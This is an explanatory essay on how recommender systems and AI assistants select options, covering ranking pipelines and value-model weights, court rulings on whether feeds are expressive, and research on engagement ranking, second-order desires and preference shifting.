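# Value judgments in how recommender systems and AI assistants select options

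## How do recommender systems and AI assistants select what a person sees?

A recommender system is software that selects a few items from a large pool to show a particular person, and ranks them. Recommender systems fill the feeds of Facebook, X and TikTok and the home pages of YouTube and Netflix, and they choose songs on Spotify and profiles on Tinder. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini now do a related job when a user asks which phone to buy or how to dress up a dog and they reply with a few suggestions. Curation is the broader term for any filtering, ranking or suggesting that determines which options a person is likely to notice. People disagree about whether curation also involves judging which options are worth presenting, and the answer depends partly on how the options are selected.

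Some selection is unavoidable because there is far too much to look at. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical study of feeds and authenticity, repeats the legal scholar Tim Wu's observation that speech is no longer scarce online, but listeners' attention is. A search engine needs a query to select items, while a recommender can suggest them without one. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, regard this as the most straightforward difference between the two. They give the example of news, where people can't search for an event they haven't heard of yet.

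### The four stages of a recommender

Platforms keep most of their code private, but the general design of their recommender systems is public. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, reconstructed it from company blogs, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. They describe a pipeline with four stages: moderation, candidate generation, ranking and re-ranking. X, formerly Twitter, is a partial exception because it has published code for its "For You" feed. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced how the code published in 2025 assembles the feed, and X (2026) described a newer version in its May 2026 release notes.

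Moderation comes first and removes items that break the law or the platform's own rules, such as pirated films, hate speech, nudity or false health advice. Automated filters do most of this work. Each filter detects one category of undesirable content, so its result depends on the item and has little to do with who might see it. The platform may also flag an item instead of removing it, then rank it lower at a later stage. As Thorburn and colleagues point out, moderation typically runs once and removes the same items for every user, whereas the later stages depend on the person and the moment.

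Candidate generation removes most of the items a person never sees, and it uses the roughest estimates of any stage. It reduces a pool of perhaps millions of items to 500 or so that might plausibly interest the user, which for a pool of one million means dropping 99.95 per cent of it. At YouTube, according to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*, this stage reduces billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. Where users follow accounts, the candidates may simply be whatever those accounts have posted since the user's last visit. Elsewhere, the platform has to predict what will interest the user with little computation. Platforms often do this with a small model that imitates the large one used later for ranking. The small model is less accurate but fast enough to run over a huge pool. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) also describes this stage as very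 lightweight, with no in-depth analysis of the items.

On X, for example, Bekavac and Mayer report that the 2025 code gathers about 1,700 posts for each feed request. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the rest come from about 35 sources that find posts by strangers. X then applies a fixed rule that removes any post older than 48 hours before scoring starts. The 2026 notes list further filters at this stage, which remove duplicates, the user's own posts, posts the user has already seen and, on the user's instructions, posts from blocked accounts or containing muted words.

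In the ranking stage, each remaining candidate receives a score meant to capture the value of showing it to this user now. The main signal is predicted engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, shares and viewing time. A model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely the user is to engage with the item in each of these ways (X's 2025 model makes 15 such estimates per post), and a formula called the value model combines the estimates into the score. Ranking doesn't remove any items itself, but a phone screen has room for only a few, so a low score is enough to keep an item out of sight.

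When a system scores each item separately, the top of the list can turn out very uniform. If one political story provokes outrage, and with it a lot of engagement, every leading item may be about that story. The ranking model in X's 2026 release cannot compare candidates with one another, so a post's score is the same whatever else is in the batch. Re-ranking corrects for this by looking at the list as a whole. Instagram has penalised successive posts from the same author in its Explore view, YouTube has experimented with a cap on similar videos within any stretch of the list, and X lowers the scores of authors who keep reappearing. The Knight-Georgetown Institute observes that sameness may hold people's attention today but wear them out over months, so even a platform that aims only for long-term engagement has reason to re-rank. The top items of the adjusted list form the slate, the short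 ordered list that the person sees, often with advertisements inserted by a separate system.

Real systems depart from this order. X also filters after ranking, and can switch on four filters that remove posts its language model, Grok, has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. Some companies are merging the stages. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) reports that the streaming service Yandex Music replaced more than 15 candidate generators, a preliminary ranker and a final ranker with a single model, and that the number of active users rose by 1.41 per cent. The model is a generative recommender, a newer type that produces a code for the user's next item much as a language model produces the next word. Most generative recommenders still work as one stage among several. Chen, Yang and colleagues found in *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) that they commonly pass a hundred to more than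 a thousand candidates to a separate ranker.

### What an AI assistant does differently

An assistant responds to a request, as a search engine does, but it names a few options instead of returning pages of results. OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* lists what affects the choice when a user wants to buy something. ChatGPT uses the query and its context, including memory of earlier conversations, along with prices, descriptions and other material from outside providers. It also applies OpenAI's safety standards and product policies. Another factor is the answers the model generates before it considers any new search results, so what it learned in training can shape the options before it looks anything up.

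In OpenAI's example, a user asks ChatGPT for goofy dog costumes. If she has previously said that she dislikes clowns, ChatGPT may leave out clown costumes. OpenAI admits that this can be a mistake, since she might have been open to them, and advises users to ask for an adjustment if something looks off. But a missing costume is harder to notice than an unsuitable one, and she is unlikely to ask for it unless she already had it in mind.

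Feeds also hide what they omit, but their omissions can be listed. An engineer at X could in principle print the 1,700 candidates behind one visit to the feed and cross out those shown. An assistant that draws on its training has no such catalogue. A web search may leave a record of the pages it returned, but there is no record of everything the model might have named and did not. The assistant produces a generated set, which is the handful of options it names in reply to a request, with no fixed catalogue in view. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) found in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* that the products often change when someone repeats the same request. The companies also do not fully document how the search selects its sources.

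### Ana's evening

For example, suppose Ana has one free evening. The pool holds six items: three near-identical thrillers, a documentary about her home town, a language lesson and an online poker table. Her screen shows three of them.

Six items allow twenty different sets of three, or eight if the thrillers count as interchangeable. If the platform does not recommend gambling, moderation removes the poker table for every user. If Ana has also never opened a language lesson, and the quick estimate at the candidate stage drops it, four items go on to ranking. The three thrillers rank above the documentary because Ana watched thrillers on her last free evenings. A re-ranking rule that allows at most two similar items then moves the documentary into third place, so Ana sees two thrillers and a film about her home town. She might have seen something else with a different rule on gambling, a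 different cap on similar items or a different viewing history, and she would have had no way of telling.

If she had asked an assistant how to spend the evening, it might have suggested one thriller, the documentary and something outside the recommender's pool of candidates, a walk along the river.

The case also distinguishes whether an option exists, whether Ana sees it, and whether she chooses it. The language lesson exists, and so does the poker table if the platform doesn't recommend it but she can still find it through search. Her option set, the options she can choose among, then has all six items, although she sees only three. If she starts a thriller, she has chosen from the three on her screen without expressing an opinion about the lesson.

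A user's choices can be hard to interpret. Brown imagines a user who skips one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds, and lists six possible explanations. The user may enjoy such videos and want more of them. The video may simply have been eye-catching, and the user may have no preference between the two, may have preferred the skipped one, or may think both are a waste of time. The user may also have been hate-watching, or not watching at all because their spouse had started talking. The recorded twelve seconds are the same in every case, so a system that relies on behaviour alone cannot tell the cases apart.

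The options a person did not choose also cause problems, which researchers have measured. Generative recommenders often go through a second round of training, in which the model proposes several candidates for a user and is rewarded for the one that matches the user's recorded next item. Because the log contains only one next item per user, the training treats the other candidates as errors. Chen and colleagues object that these candidates are the model's most plausible alternatives, and often what other people with similar histories chose next. The training could treat Ana's language lesson as an error even if it never appeared on her screen.

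On five datasets of Amazon reviews, the second round of training generally improved the first few places of the list but weakened the long list of candidates behind them. For office products, the share of test cases in which the true next item was among the model's top 500 fell from 52.8 to 47.7 per cent. Adding a training term that preserves the model's earlier ordering of the items it did not propose recovered most of the loss, so engineers can repair this particular fault. The fault arose because the training treated unchosen items as unwanted, which meant later candidate lists left out items that people would have picked.

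### Theories of the good, and autonomy

None of this settles whether Ana's slate embodies a judgment about how she should spend her evening. Discussing that question requires a few terms from political philosophy, where "the good" means what makes all or part of a life worth having.

A substantive theory of the good is a view about which activities, experiences or ways of life are worthwhile for reasons other than that someone wants them. An editor relies on such a theory if they put the language lesson on Ana's screen because they think learning is a better use of an evening than a third thriller, whatever Ana prefers.

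The American philosopher John Rawls introduced the idea of a thin theory of the good, a minimal account of what anyone would want whatever their plan of life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, his list covers money, basic rights and freedoms, opportunities and the powers that go with them, and the social conditions that allow people to respect themselves. Rawls made the list for choosing principles of justice for a whole society, not for choosing what to show someone on a screen. It might count against a poker table that could empty Ana's bank account, but it offers no obvious reason to prefer the documentary to a thriller.

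Perfectionism is the view that some ways of living are objectively better than others and that this may guide how one treats people. Perfectionists disagree about which things are good, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007), they all hold that certain activities, relationships or states of affairs are good in themselves and not because people desire or enjoy them. They can also accept that many different lives are equally good, so a perfectionist need not think that only one slate is right for Ana.

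Autonomy means living substantially on one's own terms. It differs from getting whatever one wants, because people also have second-order desires, or desires about their own desires. Ana, for example, may want another thriller but wish she did not.

Stray and colleagues doubt that a curator can avoid value judgments just by removing what is harmful. They note that a rule against false news gives no guidance on which true stories a news recommender should select, and that a system that optimises something needs an objective. In Ana's case, removing the poker table still leaves five items for three places on her screen. An engineer, editor or assistant choosing among them probably needs some view of what is worth her evening.

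## Is a ranking a judgment of value?

If Ana's feed embodies a view about what is worth her evening, the place to look for it is the value model that scores each item. Thorburn and colleagues drew up a simplified version, which Brown reproduces with its weights:

Score = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

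P(like) is the probability that the user will like the post, and dwell time is how long they spend looking at it. The numbers in front of the terms are weights, which are illustrative here. Real formulas have more terms, but Thorburn and colleagues found the same basic structure in all the major news and social media recommenders with public documentation. The first four terms concern what the user will do. The last three lower the score of posts that probably belong to a category the platform disfavours.

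Suppose either of two posts could appear at the top of the screen. Neither comes from a fake account or contains low-quality news, so the terms for those two things are zero.

| Term | Weight | Post A: estimate | Post A: points | Post B: estimate | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Share | 10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
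| Dwell time | 4 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| Clickbait | −10 | 0.10 | −1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | | 1.45 | | 1.53 |

Post B ranks higher by 0.08 points. If the platform halves the clickbait penalty, post A loses only 0.5 points for it, rises to 1.95 and moves above B, even though the posts, the user and the predictions are the same. The order would also flip if the platform kept the penalty and raised the weight on dwell time from 4 to above 4.4.

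Doubling every weight would double both scores and leave their order unchanged, so the ranking depends only on the ratios between the weights. In this formula, a share counts as much as ten likes, and a one-percentage-point increase in the probability that a post is clickbait cancels the same increase in the probability that the user shares it.

### The argument step by step

The case for treating such a ranking as a judgment of value runs as follows:

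1. Attention is scarce, so every slate leaves something out.
2. A rule for leaving things out needs a criterion, unless it is random.
3. Where the criterion has several parts, their weights trade one consideration against another.
4. To rank items by a criterion is to treat it as a reason for showing them.
5. So the ranking expresses a judgment about which items are worth showing.

Any selection has to leave something out. Even in a feed that scrolls forever, one post has to come first, and the person eventually stops scrolling. The librarian Lester Asheim made the same point about books in his 1953 essay *Not Censorship But Selection*. No library is large enough for a copy of everything in print, and equal access to the books it does own would require them all to occupy the same place on the same shelf. Scarcity makes a choice necessary but doesn't determine how it is made. Asheim thought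 it dishonest for librarians to blame space and money alone, because there are books they would not buy even if money were no problem.

### Selection by lot

A lottery would select items without a criterion. If the platform drew Ana's three items at random from the six in her pool, each of the six would have a one-in-two chance of appearing, and nobody would have compared the documentary with a thriller.

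Somebody still has to decide what goes into the draw. If moderation removes the poker table before the draw, the chance for each of the other five items rises from one in two to three in five. If the poker table stays but the three near-identical thrillers share one ticket, there are four tickets for three places, and the documentary's chance rises to three in four. Whoever drew up the pool has made the documentary more likely to appear by counting three similar films as one option.

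The pool matters even more on a large platform, where a random draw from everything uploaded would probably give Ana very little she could use. Restricting the draw to items that might interest her would again require the predictions made at the candidate stage. Giving every item an equal chance also needs a defence, perhaps that it is fair to the people who made the items. So a lottery does avoid ranking within a given pool, and the argument is right to make an exception for it, but the exception covers only the last step of the selection.

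### Whose judgment is it?

Algorithms have no opinions, so the value judgment in a ranking comes from the people who set its weights. The software that ranks post B above post A would apply a clickbait penalty of 5 in the same way as a penalty of 10. Employees usually choose the weights, using experiments on users, surveys and their own sense of what matters.

Some of the practices that Thorburn and colleagues describe would make little sense if the weights were just technical settings. Instagram gives a negative weight to the prediction that a user will click "See Fewer Posts Like This", because the click signals disapproval. If a platform makes its like button bigger, more people press it, and engineers may reduce the weight on likes because each one is now weaker evidence of what users value. In both cases, engineers are asking how well a behaviour indicates what users value.

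The question is harder when nobody picks the individual weights. Thorburn and colleagues report that Google and LinkedIn have let an algorithm choose them to maximise a single measure, such as retention (the share of users who keep coming back). Suppose a clickbait penalty of 5 retains more people than one of 10, so the algorithm chooses 5. Post A then goes to the top, though no employee decided that clickbait was only half as bad as the company used to think. An employee did decide that the weights should maximise retention, which is also a judgment, but a much coarser one, made without knowing which posts it would favour.

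An engineer who tunes the weights, a manager who picks the target and an executive who rewards the manager for meeting it can therefore share responsibility. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) recommends that platforms publish both their value model weights and the internal measures they use to assess the teams that design recommenders. If platforms published only the weights, readers could miss the decision that mattered most.

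### Predictions and reasons

A more serious objection is that a prediction is not an evaluation. The claim that a user has a 2 per cent chance of sharing post A is a forecast, which may be right or wrong. Engineers train models to make such forecasts accurately, which does not require judging whether the post is worth reading.

But a forecast alone does not determine a ranking. Two platforms could agree on every probability and still disagree about which post belongs on top, as the change in the clickbait penalty showed. Even a platform that predicted only the chance of a click would have to decide whether to put the posts most likely to be clicked at the top or the bottom. Putting them at the top assumes that a likely click is a reason to show something. If the model instead predicted which posts people would later regret reading, the posts most likely to be regretted would naturally go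 at the bottom. Some of the predictions also rely on earlier evaluations, because a model that estimates whether an article is low-quality news needs examples that someone has already classified as low-quality.

However, using a criterion doesn't always imply having a reason to prefer the items it puts first. Someone could fill Ana's screen in alphabetical order without believing that documentaries are better than thrillers. They might just want a quick, arbitrary way to choose. The argument therefore covers only rules whose designers chose the criterion because they thought it had some bearing on what to show. A value model is such a rule, since its score is supposed to capture the value of showing an item.

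A defender of engagement ranking can also compare the engineer to an election official, who counts the votes and announces a winner without judging the candidates. An engineer who ranks only by clicks could likewise say that the users judge the posts and the software only counts their clicks. This seems right about posts A and B, since the engineer may never have thought about either of them. But the engineer has judged that clicks are the votes to count, just as someone once had to decide that the candidate with the most votes should win an election. A ranking may therefore express a judgment about a rule without expressing one about the particular items.

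### For whose sake is an item worth showing?

The company that runs the platform may also simply want to make money. It could rank post A first because the post keeps people scrolling past advertisements, without believing that the post is good for anyone.

*Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026), a study in law and economics, sorts the objectives behind platforms' recommendations into sixteen categories. It takes one of them, independent advice, as the benchmark, and the other fifteen may lead a platform to depart from it systematically. Some bring in money or data immediately, such as promoting the platform's own products, selling prominence to a sponsor, creating space for advertisements or learning about a user's preferences. Others benefit the platform later, such as keeping users engaged or making them dependent on the company's other services. The rest include political influence,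 but also public welfare and the safety of the platform, so departing from independent advice is not always selfish.

Ana's feed could put the same thriller first for several reasons. The platform might own the film, or the studio might have paid for the position. The platform might want to see how she reacts to a new actor, or expect the film to bring her back tomorrow. It might have concluded that a well-informed friend would suggest this film. In each case someone has treated the thriller as worth showing, but only in the last case is this clearly for Ana's sake.

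The argument's conclusion is therefore weaker than it first sounds. A burglar judges which jewels are worth stealing, but that is not a judgment about what is good for their owner. Thorburn and colleagues describe the score as some combination of value to the user, the content provider, the platform and society. A purely commercial ranking would put all the weight on the platform. It would still reflect a judgment about what is worth showing, but that judgment would not have to include any view about how Ana should spend her evening.

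Such a ranking can still mislead her if the platform presents it as advice. X and TikTok both call their main feed "For You", which suggests that the order serves the user. Franck and Peitz point out that users often cannot observe whether an item is prominent because it is relevant, because someone paid, or because the platform favours its own offers. Ana's viewing history would explain a thriller at the top of her screen, but a commission from the studio would explain it equally well.

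### Librarians and censors

Librarians faced a similar difficulty long before feeds existed. In *Lester Asheim in Cyberspace*, Pinnell-Stevens calls Asheim's essay the definitive statement of the difference between selecting books and censoring them, and it assumes that selection involves judgment.

Asheim imagines a reader who cannot get James Joyce's *Ulysses* from the library. Customs officers may have stopped the book at the border, a local pressure group may have forced it off the shelves, or the librarian may have decided not to buy it. The reader goes without the book in each case, so we can't distinguish selection from censorship by the outcome. Asheim thinks we can't distinguish them by the smaller reach of the librarian's decision either, because in many towns the library is the only real source of books.

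The standards don't distinguish librarians from censors either. Librarians consider the author's sincerity, the quality of the writing, the likely effect on readers and the customs of the community, and censors appeal to much the same standards. Asheim concedes that all of these leave room for prejudice. For instance, people tend to find a book well written when they like its ideas.

Asheim finds the difference between selection and censorship in how people apply their standards. A selector looks for reasons to keep a book and lets its strengths outweigh minor faults, while a censor looks for reasons to reject it and may condemn five hundred pages because of a single word. A selector also judges the book rather than the author's politics or private life. Asheim defends selection as a better way of judging and doesn't claim that it avoids judgment.

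A value model only partly fits this scheme. Its penalties resemble the censor's search for faults, but a post's strengths can make up for its faults. With a clickbait penalty of 9, Post A would have lost 0.9 points and still beaten B. The engagement terms reward something positive, but it is the reaction a post is likely to get, whereas Asheim's selector was supposed to weigh what the book has to offer.

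He also describes librarians who quietly avoid a controversial book because they fear complaints. He counts this as censorship because the librarian has judged the book by "devotion to three square meals a day" and not on its merits. A platform would be doing something similar if it ranked a serious report on war lower because advertisers dislike the subject, though a post far down the feed is easier to find than a book the library never bought.

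Asheim's test depends on motives, and he admits that people tend to describe their own flatteringly, so one has to compare what they say with what they do. This may be practical for a librarian with a shelf of purchases, but it is much harder for a feed that hundreds of people helped design and that looks different to every user.

### Curated feeds in American courts

In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to regulate expression, so judges have had to decide whether a feed counts as expression. This question is narrower than whether a ranking involves a value judgment, because a company can make such a judgment without conveying a message to anyone. Even if the company does convey a message, the law may still allow some regulation.

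In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the leading case, the US Supreme Court (2024) considered laws in Texas and Florida. The Texas law barred large platforms from removing posts or making them less visible because of their viewpoint. The Court compared a platform that curates its main feed to an editor who fills a newspaper's opinion page. The majority wrote that a platform decides what to show according to its own beliefs about which messages are suitable, and that excluding only a few categories is as much an editorial choice as including only a few. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts because they had not examined everything the laws covered. In discussing Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, it warned that the record was incomplete.

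In a footnote, the majority said it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms respond "solely to how users act online", without regard to independent standards for content. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned that if people decide to remove posts that take some position on public health and write an algorithm to find them, the algorithm carries out their editorial judgment even if it does most of the deleting. She was less sure about an algorithm that just shows people whatever it predicts they will like. She also asked what would follow if a platform's owners told an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and left it to decide what was hateful.

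Several courts have since relied on the footnote. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Nelson (2025) wrote for a federal appeals court that an algorithm is more likely to count as expression if it largely carries out editorial instructions from people, and that one responding only to users' behaviour "probably is not expressive". The court did not decide whether any particular feed was expressive, because it lacked evidence about how each one worked.

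In August 2026 Judge Edward Davila went further when he refused a request from Meta, TikTok and YouTube to block a California law that restricts personalised feeds for minors. He found that the companies had so far failed to show that their feeds were expressive. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* that Davila held that moderation has a "moral valence", so barring content about self-harm is a value judgment, while ranking by engagement is not. A platform promotes cat videos because an algorithm predicts that the user will watch them, not because its board thinks cats are good. Davila called the resulting feed "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests.

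Masnick (2026), in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, objects that deciding what will reflect a person's interests is itself a judgment, and that publishers and shops make such judgments all the time. Masnick seems to have the stronger argument about the value judgment, though perhaps not about the law. Davila is right that the board need not admire cats, but it has still adopted the rule that people should see what they will probably watch, and a different board could have adopted another rule.

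The legal scholar Jack Balkin likewise argues that algorithms maximise engagement because people programmed them to. Zhao replies in *TikTok After Moody* that this argument goes too far, because if "you will find this relevant" counts as a message, even a feed sorted by date could qualify for constitutional protection. That is a reason for courts to be careful about what they protect, but it doesn't show that choosing relevance or date as the rule involves no judgment.

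Zhao proposes examining the system's inputs and its objective. If it learns only from how users interact with videos, never from the videos' subject or length, and is optimized only for engagement, it cannot pass on its makers' preferences about content. On this view, TikTok's recommender, as described in a complaint by Illinois, is not an editor. Illinois was one of fourteen states that took action against TikTok in October 2024, and Zhao reports that nearly all of them have defeated TikTok's motions to dismiss. Some of those courts relied on the footnote and others on different grounds, such as the design of endless scrolling. Courts generally accept the facts alleged in a complaint as true at that stage, so these decisions do not establish how TikTok works.

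Another federal appeals court described TikTok differently in *Anderson v. TikTok*. It said that TikTok's algorithm "is not based solely on a user's online inputs" and treated its recommendations as the company's own speech, according to the Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak*. This weakened TikTok's defense, because the federal law that generally shields platforms from liability for other people's posts does not cover their own speech. TikTok itself told Davila that its feed conveys the message that the content is "consistent with our values". In June 2026, the judge rehearing the Florida case again treated moderation as protected, although he refused to decide the case for either side without a trial, as Masnick (2026) reports in *Judge Says Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey*.

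Much therefore depends on whether any large feed responds only to behaviour. Zhao cites the legal scholars Evelyn Douek and Genevieve Lakier, who think the number of such algorithms is "probably close to nil". Thorburn and colleagues also conclude that no real platform optimises only for engagement. In their simplified value model, the four engagement terms might fall within the Supreme Court's footnote, but the three penalties apply standards that do not come from the user's behaviour. On engagement alone, post A would score 2.45 and post B 1.53. B ranks first only because someone at the platform decided that clickbait should count against a post, and that decision looks like a value judgment even on Davila's account.

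## Is it neutral to show people what they click on, or simply the newest items?

Judge Davila's image of a mirror suggests how a platform might avoid judging what is worth Ana's evening. It could rank items by engagement alone, so that the order depends on her own behaviour, or it could make no predictions about her and put the newest items first. Someone would still have to choose the rule, but they might do so because it doesn't favour any particular idea of a good life.

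A platform is neutral in aim if it does not intend to favour any view of the good, and neutral in justification if its reasons for its ranking rule do not depend on such a view. It is neutral in effect if the rule gives no view an advantage. An engineer who has never thought about documentaries may be neutral towards them in aim and still run a feed that ranks them too low for most users to see.

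### The case for following clicks

The best defence of engagement ranking is that it follows each person's own choices. An editor who puts the language lesson on Ana's screen replaces her idea of a good evening with their own. A feed based on clicks shows thrillers to people who watch thrillers and lessons to people who take lessons, so nobody at the platform has to decide which of them is spending the evening better. It can also pick up tastes that people would find hard to describe or embarrassing to admit. And it is based on what people spend time on, whereas in a survey they can claim to love documentaries they never watch.

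Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from behaviour, from stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked. Engagement ranking does well when judged by behaviour. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) cites Twitter's own experiments, in which people spent more time on the platform with an engagement-ranked timeline than with the newest tweets first.

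The defence assumes that behaviour reveals what a person prefers, and that what she prefers when she clicks should count for more than what she thinks before or afterwards. It also assumes that the feed measures her preferences without changing them.

Brown describes a user who stops at a video because their spouse has started talking. Such accidents are a problem for the idea that behaviour reveals preference, but perhaps a small one, because they should mostly cancel out over hundreds of evenings. But if Ana regularly does something she would rather not do, the resulting errors won't cancel out.

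### Wanting to want something

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt described this kind of conflict as one between a first-order desire, which is for a thing or an activity, such as another thriller, and a second-order desire, which is about another desire. His standard case is an addict who wants a drug and also wants to be rid of that desire. When the addict takes the drug, he satisfies the stronger desire of the moment, yet Frankfurt calls him a "passive bystander" to the forces that move him.

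Brown bases part of his account of authenticity on this idea. He says that, in one sense, people are true to themselves when they act on desires they endorse on reflection. He imagines a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and wishes she were a painter. She goes to work every day, so her behaviour suggests that she wants to be a lawyer, and in a way she does.

Brown argues that recommender systems frustrate second-order desires by design, because they rely on behaviour that cannot reveal those desires. He follows the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that nobody can work out a person's preferences by observing their choices alone. Someone who sees a smoker light a cigarette can't tell whether the smoker is enjoying a well-earned reward or feeling ashamed of buying another pack. *Recommender Systems, Autonomy and User Engagement* (2023) also raises the worry that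 recommenders may not give people the chance to form second-order desires at all.

There is some evidence that the conflict is common. Brown cites an experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, who let people set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. Without being paid to, 78 per cent set limits that constrained their use and kept those limits through the final weeks. The limits cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. A platform that ranks by viewing time would have treated those 22 minutes as something people wanted.

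Brown's claim that behaviour cannot reveal second-order desires is a little too strong, though. Setting a time limit and pressing "See Fewer Posts Like This" are also behaviour. A platform could give such actions more weight than clicks, but they are much rarer than clicks.

It is also unclear why second-order desires should always take priority. Ana might wish she didn't enjoy thrillers only because her friends look down on them, in which case the wish may be less her own than the enjoyment. Brown answers that second-order desires should come from an understanding of what would make this particular person flourish. That seems right, but to apply it, a platform would need a view about what makes people flourish, and engagement ranking was supposed to avoid the need for one.

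### When longer sessions leave people worse off

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan model the conflict mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). They compare a platform to the host of a party. A guest empties a bowl of potato chips without thinking, and the host, who only wants to please, refills it. The guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

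The user in the model looks at one item after another. If an item appeals to her impulsive side, she goes straight on to the next. If it doesn't, her reflective side decides whether to stop. The outcome depends on four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of an item to her reflective side while she is still interested.
- *W* is the value of what she could be doing instead in the same time.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that her reflective side wants another.
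- *p* is the probability that an item triggers the impulse to continue, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its "moreishness".

If she uses the platform at all, the expected length of her session and her expected welfare are:

Items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items she sees while she is still interested, each of which gives her a net gain of v − W. The second covers the items she sees on impulse after that. She gains nothing from these and loses W on each, because she could have been doing something else.

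Suppose Ana is watching short clips, with v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8. If the platform changes only how moreish the clips are, the formulas give these results:

| Moreishness (p) | Clips viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.833 (five-sixths) | 10 | 0 |
| Higher still | 0 | 0 |

At a moreishness of 0.8, Ana watches five clips that she is glad to have seen and four that she isn't. Her viewing has risen by 80 per cent and her welfare has fallen by 80 per cent. If moreishness exceeds five-sixths, her reflective side expects the evening to leave her worse off, so she doesn't open the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only the moreishness of its content, the level that maximises viewing always reduces the user's net welfare to zero. As the platform increased moreishness, it would see engagement rise steadily until its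 keenest users suddenly quit.

Suppose the platform instead makes the clips interesting for longer, by raising q from 0.8 to about 0.89 and leaving p at zero. Ana again watches nine clips, but her welfare is now 9 instead of 1. A platform that observes only session length could not tell the two cases apart, even if it cared only about her welfare. This is why Kleinberg and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental than the pursuit of advertising money.

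The model is theoretical and can't be used to estimate how many real sessions resemble either case. It also doesn't imply that moreish content is always bad, since making items more compulsive can raise welfare, up to a point, if the more compulsive items are also more enjoyable on reflection. The most debatable step is counting the reflective side's preferences as the user's real ones. Kleinberg and colleagues openly adopt this as a perspective, but someone who plans every evening too strictly might be better off giving in to impulse now and then. Choosing between Ana's clicks and her considered opinion of them is therefore a value judgment too.

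### Feeds that change what people want

Recommendations sometimes change people rather than only reflecting their tastes, and the change can be welcome. Brown describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". In Brown's view, the recommendations raised a question that only House could answer. A feed that showed her only what she had asked for might never have raised it.

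People can also draw the wrong conclusion about themselves from a feed. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who sees many posts aimed at conservative Muslim women, decides she must be behaving like one of them, and sees less of her conservative relatives. But the system may have chosen the posts because of where in London she lives. Brown concludes that recommendations reliably help people understand themselves only if the platform explains its choices.

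Preference shaping becomes more worrying when a system benefits from it. A recommender that learns to maximise engagement over a long period can succeed by finding what Ana likes or by making her like things that are easier to supply. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll et al., 2022) compared recommenders on simulated users. In one test, a system trained only for engagement scored 7.49 by the preferences users ended up with, but −0.08 by the preferences they had started with. Adding a penalty for shifting preferences changed the scores to 5.28 and 6.21. The penalised system therefore looks worse if judged only by whether users like what they now see. Real people are less predictable than simulated ones, and House's case shows that starting preferences aren't always the right standard. But we can't tell from clicks alone whether a recommender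 has satisfied a preference or produced it.

### Asking Twitter users what they wanted to see

Milli and colleagues tested how far engagement ranking departs from what people say they want. They published their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. They recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States between 11 and 27 February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also gathered the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, including on whether they wanted to see tweets like each one when they used Twitter.

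The table gives the main differences between the algorithm's selection and the newest tweets. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the ratings of the newest tweets varied. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
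| How readers felt about their own political out-group | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

The algorithm did slightly better than date order at choosing tweets that people said they wanted, so the audit doesn't show that engagement ranking ignores their wishes. The political tweets it selected, however, were angrier than those selected by date order, and people said they wanted them less. Both sets of tweets came from the same people's accounts, so it is harder to attribute the anger to whom they had chosen to follow.

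One remedy is to rank tweets by what people say they want to see. Milli and colleagues simulated this by keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the roughly twenty that person had rated. The resulting timelines were less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's, but nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. The timelines contained less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much as before towards the other side.

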